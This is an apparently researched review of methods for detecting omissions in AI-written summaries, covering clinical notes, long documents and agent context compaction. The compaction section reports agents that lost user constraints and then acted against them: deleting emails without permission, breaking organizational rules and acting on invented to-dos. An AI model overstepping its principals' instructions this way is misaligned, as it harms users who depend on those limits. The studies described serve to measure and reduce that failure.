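A better test uses notes with naturally occurring omissions. Fox and colleagues ran three of the judges on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. Their earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no failure of any kind in the other 174.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight plain judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
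| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call that lists facts | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single call with a stricter cutoff | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The cutoffs that worked on the benchmark produced far too many false alarms on real notes. With a stricter cutoff, the single call caught slightly more than the plain judge, with about half the false alarms. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one on the benchmark, mainly because the plain judge did far better on real notes than on planted errors. A real note can have several faults at once, which may make it easier to flag.

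Some of the "false" alarms were probably correct. The audit was strict enough to reject many genuine omissions, so some of the 174 notes were incomplete. The pipeline's explanations were fairly accurate. It flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission and named the confirmed fact in 34 of them, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still includes the fact elsewhere. In the 57 pairs of this kind, the pipeline flagged none of the flawed notes and the single call flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate alone would produce.

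A longer summary of the meeting might list "The launch moves to June" under "Decisions", without the condition, and "Priya runs the safety test that the launch depends on" under "Tasks". A judge that checks whether the summary contains the condition should find that it does, so a detection rate of zero partly reflects correct checking. But an events manager who reads only the decisions could still pay the deposit without knowing that the launch depends on the test.

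Fox and colleagues argue that these cases matter because the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 pairs they built. But most of these notes still convey the fact, though in the wrong place. Excluding them raises the pipeline's detection rate from 24.6% to 30.5%, and the single call's from 36.9% to 44.1%. Checking each section separately might catch the misplaced facts, but Fox and colleagues haven't tried it.

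### A direct prompt that worked

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because the simplest of their three methods did best. They measured the coverage of answers to questions, which they call "comprehensiveness", against a set of source texts:

- **Entailment.** A model splits the answer and the sources into short statements and removes the irrelevant source statements. It then tests which statements imply which others. A source statement is missing if nothing in the answer implies it.
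- **Question answering.** A model writes questions about the texts, answers them from the answer and from each source, and compares the results.
- **Direct prompting.** A model receives everything at once and lists the relevant facts that the answer covers and those it lacks.

In a human check of 50 outputs from each method, direct prompting was fully correct 88% of the time, question answering 66% and entailment 48%.

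Dejl and colleagues think entailment did worst because it compares statements without their context. It is also slow, because with *r* statements in the answer and *c* relevant ones in the sources, it needs 2*rc* + *c*(*c* − 1) comparisons. Even a three-fact summary of the ten-fact meeting record would need 150. Question answering needs fewer because it compares only answers to the same question.

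Direct prompting's lead was less clear in a larger automatic test on two datasets. Its best version agreed with the known labels 85% of the time, compared with 81% for question answering, but its results depended more on the choice of model. On the dataset with longer texts, question answering was significantly better with three of the five models, and direct prompting sometimes failed to recognize a fact stated in different words.

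The results conflict with those of Fox and colleagues mostly because the two papers use "direct" differently. Dejl and colleagues' prompt makes the model list the covered and missing facts, rather than only asking whether anything is missing. This is much like the single call that worked for Fox and colleagues. The omissions Dejl and colleagues tested were probably also easier to find. Their sources contradicted each other, and an answer might reflect only one side, which leaves out much more than a clinical note missing a single fact.

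The choice of method also changes the coverage score. Direct prompting gave average coverage of 83% and question answering gave 71% for the same model's answers to 500 questions from Reddit. Dejl and colleagues suggest that question answering gives lower scores because it divides the sources into more facts, so there are more for an answer to miss.

### Do people have the same blind spot?

Limited evidence suggests that people don't find omissions much harder to notice than other errors, so the problem may lie in language models rather than in the task. In a study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

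People therefore miss many omissions, but apparently no more often than they miss other mistakes. This conclusion rests largely on one study of a different kind of text, and Fox and colleagues didn't ask people to review the pairs of notes in their own study.

Reviewers do better when they can consult the source. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure that Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, but a missing word, unlike a missing fact, often leaves a sentence visibly incomplete.

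## Finding omissions in summaries of long documents

Checking a summary against a list of facts is practical when the list is short. The medical consultations that Fox and colleagues used had about 39 important facts each. A hospital record or government report can hold thousands of facts, and a good summary leaves out most of them. Evaluators usually have no reference summary to show which facts to include, because people generally use a model to summarize documents that don't already have a good summary.

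A long document contains so many facts that, even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber the real omissions. Suppose a source contains 1,000 facts and its summary wrongly leaves out 10. A detector that finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the other 990 would return about 60 candidates, and a reviewer would have to check them all to rule out the roughly 50 false alarms.

### Judges' ratings of long summaries

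The simplest method is to give a judge the source and the summary and ask it to rate the coverage. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tried this with three open models. They also pooled the three models' ratings by majority vote. This table shows how well the results matched human ratings of coverage, as a rank correlation (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones):

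| Evaluator | Research papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.26 | −0.31 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Best older automatic measure | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On government reports, none of these judges did better than chance. Another way of using Llama reached 0.36, but that wasn't statistically significant. The older measures look much better, but Nguyen and colleagues tried about 20 of them, so the best score is probably partly due to luck.

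Nguyen and colleagues blame the length of the reports, which they say averaged 27,631 words. That is probably a count of characters, which would put the average under 5,000 words, because they also say the summaries averaged 2,658 words, and the systems that wrote them could produce at most 512 tokens. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), who built the systems and collected the human ratings, report that limit in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* The research papers were almost as long as the reports, and Llama and the majority vote did moderately well on those, so length alone can't explain the failure.

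Part of the explanation may be how people rated coverage. Koh and colleagues' annotators estimated how many of a reference summary's main ideas appeared in each model's summary. The judges had no reference summary, so they had to decide what was important. If the judges disagreed with the person who wrote the reference, the correlation would fall even if they understood the report perfectly.

The evidence is also limited, because the correlations appear to compare the average scores of only 12 systems on 17 reports, and all 12 were versions of BART or PEGASUS. The judges were small models, and today's best models may do much better. Still, a high coverage rating for a summary of a long document is weak evidence of good coverage unless the judge has done well on similar documents.

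This also limits the other half of LLM-ReSum, which rewrites a summary if a judge rates any quality below 4 out of 5. In a test on news, research papers and patents, people preferred the rewritten version's coverage 97% of the time. But rewriting starts only if the judge detects a problem. For research papers, the average coverage rating was 4.41 both before and after rewriting, so the judge can only have triggered very few changes.

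### Looking for gaps with embeddings

EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun and colleagues published in 2025, needs no judge. It takes only the source and the summary, and turns the text of each into embeddings, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses a standard statistical method, kernel density estimation, to estimate how crowded each region is. In general, if *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the embeddings of a text, the density at a point *x* is:

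$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x - x_i)$$

Here *K* is a smooth bump that is highest at zero, so the density is high wherever many embeddings lie close together. A region with a lot of source text but little summary text nearby may represent a topic the summary left out. The method outputs a set of such regions.

Lin and colleagues describe this method as inexpensive but note that it ignores importance. In the meeting example, several remarks about the logo would form a denser cluster than the single sentence that makes the launch depend on a safety test. The method would probably also miss the omission in Summary 1, because "Priya runs the safety test" lies close to the missing condition.

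Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their own version of EmbedKDECheck on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contains a chosen fact. Its AUROC was 0.501, about the same as guessing, which scores 0.5. A perfect detector scores 1. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that lacks its fact than to a randomly chosen one that contains it.

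That result is a little unfair to the method, because the original may work better than the version they built, and many of the pairs differ by a single detail. In one pair, "nearly three quarters" of schools became "a large share", which would barely change an embedding. A method that looks for sparse regions could still detect that a whole topic is missing.

### Scoring every sentence and limiting the misses

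CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, has a judge assess every sentence in the source. It has four steps:

1. **Label examples.** GPT-5 labels each source sentence for importance and coverage, as it did for the omission rates given earlier. A summary by a person serves as its guide to importance.
2. **Score sentences.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant, and as covered, partly covered or omitted. It does this five times, and CARE averages the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.
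3. **Set two thresholds.** CARE uses the examples to decide how important a sentence must look, and how likely to be missing, before a reviewer sees it.
4. **Show candidates.** In a new document, CARE highlights every source sentence that passes both thresholds.

Suppose GPT-5-mini rates the condition on the launch as essential four times and relevant once. Its importance score is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 0.9. If the model labels the condition omitted three times and partly covered twice, its omission score is 0.8. Both scores exceed the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, so the reviewer would see the sentence.

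CARE's main feature is a statistical guarantee. At the settings Bedi and colleagues used, they can be 95% confident that its thresholds miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. A hospital could choose a stricter or looser limit.

CARE tests the 441 possible pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pair that shows reviewers everything. This is safer than picking the pair that does best on the examples, because with so many to choose from, one might do well by luck. A pair passes if one with a true miss rate above 15% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well on the examples. Testing stops at the first failure, and CARE uses the passing pair that shows reviewers the fewest sentences.

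This also sets a minimum number of examples. If the true miss rate were above 15%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* documents would be at most 0.85ⁿ. This bound is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19, so no pair can pass with fewer than 19 examples. If a pair has fewer, CARE shows the reviewer the whole source.

A possible omission has to pass both thresholds to be flagged. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold alone and then added one for coverage, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document, because the second threshold filtered out real omissions that the first had let through.

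The guarantee applies to the average over documents, and CARE still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents. It also holds only if new documents resemble the examples, and only for omissions as GPT-5 labels them. When two clinicians relabeled 15 doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions on average by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

### How much reviewers have to read

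CARE stayed within its limit on all five types of medical text, but on long documents it did so by showing reviewers most of the source:

| Source | Sentences in source | Sentences shown | Share of source shown | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 | 26% | 90% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 15 | 29% | 89% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 71 | 62% | 90% |
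| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 236 | 66% | 91% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 | 72% | 92% |

The summaries in the last three rows are much shorter than their sources. Reviewers most need help with these documents, but CARE saves them only about a third of the reading. In the discharge records, where clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, about 19% of the sentences CARE shows repeat ones it has already shown.

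Most of the sentences CARE shows a reviewer aren't omissions. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labeled 279 of 1,808 source sentences as omissions, or about 17 per stay. CARE would therefore show a reviewer 71 sentences per stay to catch about 16 omissions.

Those 279 omissions are 15% of all the sentences but 49% of the 574 that GPT-5 rated important. The 49% matches the 48.6% omission rate that Bedi and colleagues report for hospital stays, so their rates are almost certainly shares of the important sentences. A summary of a typical discharge record therefore omits far fewer sentences than the 219 estimated earlier from their 61% rate.

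Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's highlights and 38 without. The clinicians marked important information that was missing from each summary and then edited it. These are the average shares of omissions found:

| Omissions found | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| By the clinician or CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| By the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
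| By CARE | – | 56.7% |

Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. The rise to 79.0% is the trial's main result, but it counts every omission that CARE highlighted, including those the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own rate rose by about 10 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

In an automatic check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts in both groups. The trial therefore shows that CARE can show reviewers more omissions, but not that it makes the finished summary more complete. Reviewers also can't rely on the highlights alone, since the clinicians found another 22.3% of the omissions that CARE hadn't flagged.

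### Learning importance from past summaries

CARE takes a lot of computation because a language model has to judge the importance of every sentence. MED-OMIT, by Schumacher and colleagues, also relies on a model's judgment, through a simulated diagnosis. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, instead learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used.

Each of the 5,000 hospital admissions in their data comes with a clinician's written account of the stay. GPT-5-mini labeled every sentence in the notes as stated directly in that account, reflected indirectly or absent. A much smaller model then learned to predict these labels from the sentence, its position and the rest of the record. To check a new summary, OmitEHR does the following:

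1. The small model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include it.
2. An LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100 sentences.
3. OmitEHR lists the sentences that the summary doesn't cover, with the highest-ranked first.

The judge checks at most 100 sentences, however long the record is. Checking a summary took about 18 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, or 20 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Also using these models to judge importance cost about six times as much. Labeling the training data cost $678, which a hospital would pay only once.

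The 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary reported earlier came from OmitEHR. For the same 25 summaries, the two clinicians also reviewed the top ten candidates from a full LLM pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini judged importance:

| Result | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
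| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's lead is larger under the stricter standard, but about 44% of its candidates were false alarms according to both clinicians. The clinicians usually rejected a candidate because it wasn't important enough. The two pipelines did about equally well on the single top candidate.

A stronger model might also judge importance better than GPT-5-mini. On 300 sentences that clinicians had themselves labeled, even GPT-5-mini ranked importance about as well as OmitEHR (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance).

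The test doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read whole records to find out. It probably missed some because of the 100-sentence limit. An average test admission had about 220 sentences that the clinician's account reflected in some way, and the top 100 contained 52% of them on average. Many of the others probably repeat the same facts. When Lin and colleagues retrained the model to find only sentences that the account stated directly, the top 100 contained 78.5% of them.

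### What the model inherits from past habits

OmitEHR learns what clinicians include in their summaries, even when they leave out something they should have included. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention that a test result is still pending, the model will learn to rank such sentences low, and it will fail to flag a summary that omits one. Similarly, a model trained on minutes that record decisions but not their conditions would rank the June launch high and the safety test low.

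Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the old summaries may not contain everything important. Fox and colleagues' audit, which found many facts missing from clinicians' reference notes, suggests that this is a real problem. CARE has a similar problem because GPT-5 uses a human summary to judge what is important.

A simple model that used only the words in each sentence predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.767, not far below OmitEHR's 0.828. Much of what OmitEHR learns may therefore be which kinds of fact clinicians usually mention. If so, it should be good at catching routine omissions, such as a missing diagnosis, and worse at catching the omission of an unusual fact that matters for one patient.

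The data also come from internal medicine at a single academic hospital, so other departments and hospitals would probably need their own training data. If recent summaries began as drafts by language models, updating OmitEHR on them could train it to treat those models' usual omissions as acceptable.

### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact, which someone has to choose first. The method replaces that fact in the source with another of the same kind, for example changing "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds", and leaves the summary unchanged. A language model should then assign the summary a lower probability if it states the original fact, because it no longer matches the source, and nearly the same probability as before if it omits the fact.

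Let *X* be the source, *X*′ the altered source, and *S* a summary made up of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*_T. The average log-probability of the summary is:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

The method averages the drop, ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′), over up to three replacements. A small drop suggests an omission.

In the meeting example, the altered record might state that the launch goes ahead only if the board approves. Suppose the average log-probability of Summary 2 falls by 0.15, from −1.20 to −1.35, while that of Summary 1 falls by 0.01, from −1.10 to −1.11. Summary 1 is then more likely to lack the condition because its drop is smaller.

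Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on the same 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which of four open models calculated the probabilities. The best other method they tried reached 0.640. Two controls show that the method responds to the chosen fact. The AUROC fell to about 0.54 when they used replacements meant for other examples, and it was no better than chance when they deleted unrelated text.

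It also responds to the wording of that fact in the source. In one pair of summaries, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly identified the summary with the omission. But replacing "simple" with "straightforward", which means the same thing, changed the probabilities enough to reverse the order of the two summaries.

To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average effect of harmless rewording. The AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The closest comparable scores, for a single replacement, were 0.713 to 0.779, so the correction removed more than half of the method's advantage over guessing.

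The method also did better on some kinds of fact than others. With one model and a single replacement, the AUROC was 0.888 for quantities, 0.766 for qualifications and 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions. The condition on the launch is a qualification, one of the harder kinds.

### From short passages to long documents

COVERAGE-TRACE hasn't yet been shown to work on long documents. In the test, the researchers gave the models only 3,500 characters (roughly 600 words) of each source and made sure the passage contained the chosen fact. Koh and colleagues located the content of reference summary sentences in research papers and government reports. They estimate that a system limited to the first 1,000 tokens would lose about 80% of that content, and one limited to the first 8,000 would still lose about 20%. To use COVERAGE-TRACE on a long report, someone would have to find the right passage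 for every fact.

Long documents also repeat facts. If the record mentions the safety test on pages 3 and 30, changing only the first mention leaves the summary consistent with the second. An automatic check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, including some where a repeated mention was left unchanged. Excluding the 12 barely changed the results, but repetition would be much more common in a full-length source.

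It's also unclear what COVERAGE-TRACE adds once someone has chosen a fact, since strong models are already good at checking whether a summary contains a given fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues compared the method with small models and local versions of other methods, so their results don't show that it beats a strong judge that is given the fact.

### Cost, access and workload

The four methods need different things and give reviewers different results:

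| Method | Preparation | Model access | Running cost | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKDECheck | None reported | An embedding model | Low | Parts of the source that the summary may not cover |
| CARE | At least 19 labeled examples | An LLM judge | $0.87 per summary for the longest records | 26% to 72% of the source |
| OmitEHR | Thousands of past summaries | A small trained model and an LLM judge | $0.03 to $0.13 per summary | A ranked list, with ten candidates reviewed in the test |
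| COVERAGE-TRACE | A list of facts and replacements | A model that gives token probabilities | Up to four model runs per fact | A score for each fact |

The dollar figures come from different records, so they are only a rough guide. COVERAGE-TRACE could easily cost the most on a long source, because the model has to process the source again for every replacement. Checking 100 facts with three replacements each would take 301 runs, or about 9 million tokens for a 30,000-token source. OmitEHR's judge used about 47,000 input tokens to check 100 sentences.

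Access to models may matter more than cost, because some hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company. CARE can run on a small local model instead, but when Bedi and colleagues tried one, the share of a doctor–patient conversation that reviewers had to read rose from 29% to 84%. COVERAGE-TRACE works with open models that a hospital can run itself, but not with services that return only text.

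The main choice for reviewers is between CARE and OmitEHR, and it resembles the trade-off between coverage and focus. CARE limits the share of omissions it misses, but on long documents its list of candidates is too long to save much time. OmitEHR's list is short enough to read in full, but reviewers can't tell how much is missing from it.

Combining CARE and OmitEHR might work better than using either alone. CARE can set its thresholds using scores from any model, so OmitEHR's ranking could replace the expensive importance ratings. CARE's guarantee would still hold with a less accurate ranking, but reviewers would have to read more of the source.

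## When an agent's summary replaces its own history

An AI agent carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly and performing the actions it requests, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model has no memory between calls, so the agent sends it the history each time, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of every action. On a long task, this history can outgrow the model's input limit. Most agents then use context compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

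1. The history grows until it reaches a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the input limit.
2. A model, usually the one doing the task, summarizes the work so far.
3. The agent discards the history from the model's input and continues from the summary.
4. When the input fills up again, the model writes a new summary, based on the old one and whatever has happened since.

Many agents save the full history to disk, so they could summarize it from scratch before each call, but that would be slow and expensive. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

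An events manager who doubts Summary 1 in the meeting example can check the record, but after compaction an agent usually works from the summary alone. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it. Later summaries can't restore an omitted fact, because they build on the earlier ones.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured this loss in 20 real agent configurations, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction prompt from the coding agent Claude Code. The summaries kept 53% of the safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five. If each compaction had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have survived all five, so some rules are probably easier to keep than others.

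The loss can also be all or nothing. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), 106 of an agent's 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts that the researchers tracked. The other two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches had happened to bring the facts back into its history, but the next summary omitted them again.

### Instructions that should outlast the summary

Suppose the events manager asks an agent to book a hall for the June launch and adds, "Don't pay a deposit until I confirm." After a long comparison of venues, the agent writes this summary: "Goal: book a hall for June. Best venue found. Next step: pay the deposit." The summary covers the task well but omits the instruction to wait for confirmation.

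Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such an instruction a side constraint. It comes from the user, governs how the system carries out a task, and still applies later in the session. Removing it leaves the goal unchanged but changes which behavior is acceptable. They distinguish five types, which in this example might be:

- **Action:** "Don't pay a deposit until I confirm."
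- **Information:** "Don't tell the venues our budget."
- **Process:** "Get three quotes before you recommend one."
- **Preference:** "Choose somewhere near a station if you can."
- **Output:** "Keep your replies under 100 words."

The first test covered a single constraint and was prompted by a user's report that an agent had deleted emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them.

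The summary had lost the constraint in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent did so in 37% of sessions where the constraint was missing and 8% where it survived. Keeping an instruction in the summary helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

### How CONPACT tests a compactor

CONPACT, the test suite that Wang and colleagues built, uses 15 constraints, three of each type, in chat, tool use and research. In the standard version, the researchers add a constraint to the first user message in a history of about 100,000 tokens. They then compact the history and measure two things.

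**Retention** measures whether the summary still contains the constraint. GPT-5.4 judges this, and its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries in a blind check.

**Compliance** is whether a model that receives the summary follows the constraint. The model chooses between two responses, only one of which complies, so it would be right about half the time by guessing. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues calculate:

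$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *c*_summary is the compliance rate after compaction, *c*_none is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and *c*_restated is the rate when the constraint appears again after the summary. In one case these rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so effective retention was about 28%.

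This table shows how often each compactor retained the constraint:

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important tokens) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
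| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, but hardly any of these systems were close to it. GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested on longer histories and fewer cases, averaged 50%, and the other six rows averaged 6%.

The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. That may explain why GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research, but the same model and prompt kept only 6.7% in chat. The researchers made each standard chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations. A model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, although the constraints began with "For the rest of this session".

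Constraints that came later in the history survived more often. With gpt-oss and the Pi prompt, retention in the tool-use setting was 36% for the first user message, 57% for a middle one and 80% for the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because later messages are closer to the instruction to summarize. Retention was also higher in shorter histories, at around 90% for 10,000 tokens in the same setting. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in software bug reports and feature requests, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

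Agents can ignore old instructions even when compaction hasn't removed them, and an instruction 100,000 tokens back may have little effect. With the full history and the constraint intact, gpt-oss complied only 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% when there was no constraint. Two other models in the tool-use setting complied more often when given a summary than when given the full history.

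### Swapping one model's summary for another's

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that missing rules cause violations. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was visible in the full history, but after one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of sessions.

Chen then gave some models summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. When Chen put the missing rule back into a summary, GLM's violation rate fell from 60% to zero.

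The rise was 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, but only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Models tend to refuse to break general safety norms anyway, so a test that uses only obvious dangers can miss the loss.

### Why task scores barely change

Salle and colleagues tested how compaction affects performance on long tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program. They lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, which makes an agent compact much more often. GPT-5.4 went from about 2 compactions per run to 15. Scores stayed about the same for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both accept around a million tokens of input. The score for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a limit of 400,000 tokens, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the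 paper-reproduction test but did not fall on the programming test. The study covered only a few tasks, usually with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

The summaries preserved rules less reliably than scores. The programming task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Opus also compacted less often, so part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from Opus dropping out of the later averages. The study doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, which began before the first compaction.

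The researchers tested how summaries handle instructions that users give during a session, using 44 real coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied at compaction, and another pass checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall they kept 81%, far more than most compactors in CONPACT, though the two tests use different models and kinds of instruction.

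Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks hide these losses because the goal is fixed and the agent's work is on disk. If the summary omits a function that the agent has already written, the agent can open the file. But an instruction such as "Don't touch the billing code" may exist only in a message that the agent no longer has. The final score usually measures whether the program works, so an agent can break that instruction without losing points.

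*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between facts an agent can look up again and facts that depend on the history. Looking up a fact again may save the task but takes extra steps. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed, but compaction still raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Some agents kept rechecking values that were still in their memory.

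### Stale results and invented tasks

Over-inclusion is a bigger problem here than in a summary for a person, because the model reprocesses the extra material at every call. The importance of a detail also changes as the work proceeds. *When to Forget* (2026) measured the value of the same record of six failed checks at two points in one task and found that it differed.

Old material can also mislead an agent. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent filling in expense forms did better with only its last five actions and their results than with its full history, probably because older results described form values that had since changed.

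Compaction can also add things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps, so the model has to plan as well as summarize. In summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt, about 68% of the open to-dos had no apparent basis in the results of the agent's actions or the previous summary.

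In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". In the agent's summary, this became a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed in two of three runs. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in the summary. Earlier results supported only 4 of those 29 entries.

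Their remedy, source-judged compaction, edits each summary before the agent uses it:

1. Split the summary into entries.
2. Search the results of the agent's actions for passages relevant to each entry.
3. Have a judge model estimate the probability that the entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary.
4. Delete entries that score below 0.5, and leave the rest unchanged.

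This removed 13% to 21% of entries and made summaries 14% to 27% shorter. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts:

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

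Pruning recovered much of the loss from compaction. But Min and Chen forced compaction at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens to make it happen within short tasks, so the gains may differ in ordinary use.

The judge considers where an entry came from but ignores how important it is, so the method also doesn't test focus directly. Pruning keeps stale results that have a source, and it can create omissions by deleting useful plans that lack one. In one task, it deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

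Side constraints could be at particular risk because they come from the user rather than from the results of actions. In these tests, the user's only instruction stayed visible after compaction, but Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations the judge would have to count earlier user messages as a source.

### How short a summary can safely be

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a game. An opponent chooses the history, and the compactor writes a message within a length limit. The agent then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. In the *selection* game, the compactor can only keep some of the original items. In the *generation* game, it can write anything, as a summarizing model does.

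The generation game is provably equivalent to an older problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice has the history, Bob has the question, and Alice can send Bob one message without knowing the question. The smallest budget for a given error rate equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with that error rate. Existing results about this problem therefore apply to agents.

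Suppose an agent has noted which of four software packages a program uses, and the user may later ask about any of them. Four bits can record all 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, with one yes-or-no bit per package. Three bits allow only eight messages, so at least two combinations must share a message, and the agent will get some question wrong for one of them. *KVMem* (2026) makes the same argument about summaries in general. Selection needs more room, because if each package's name takes two bits, keeping all four names takes eight.

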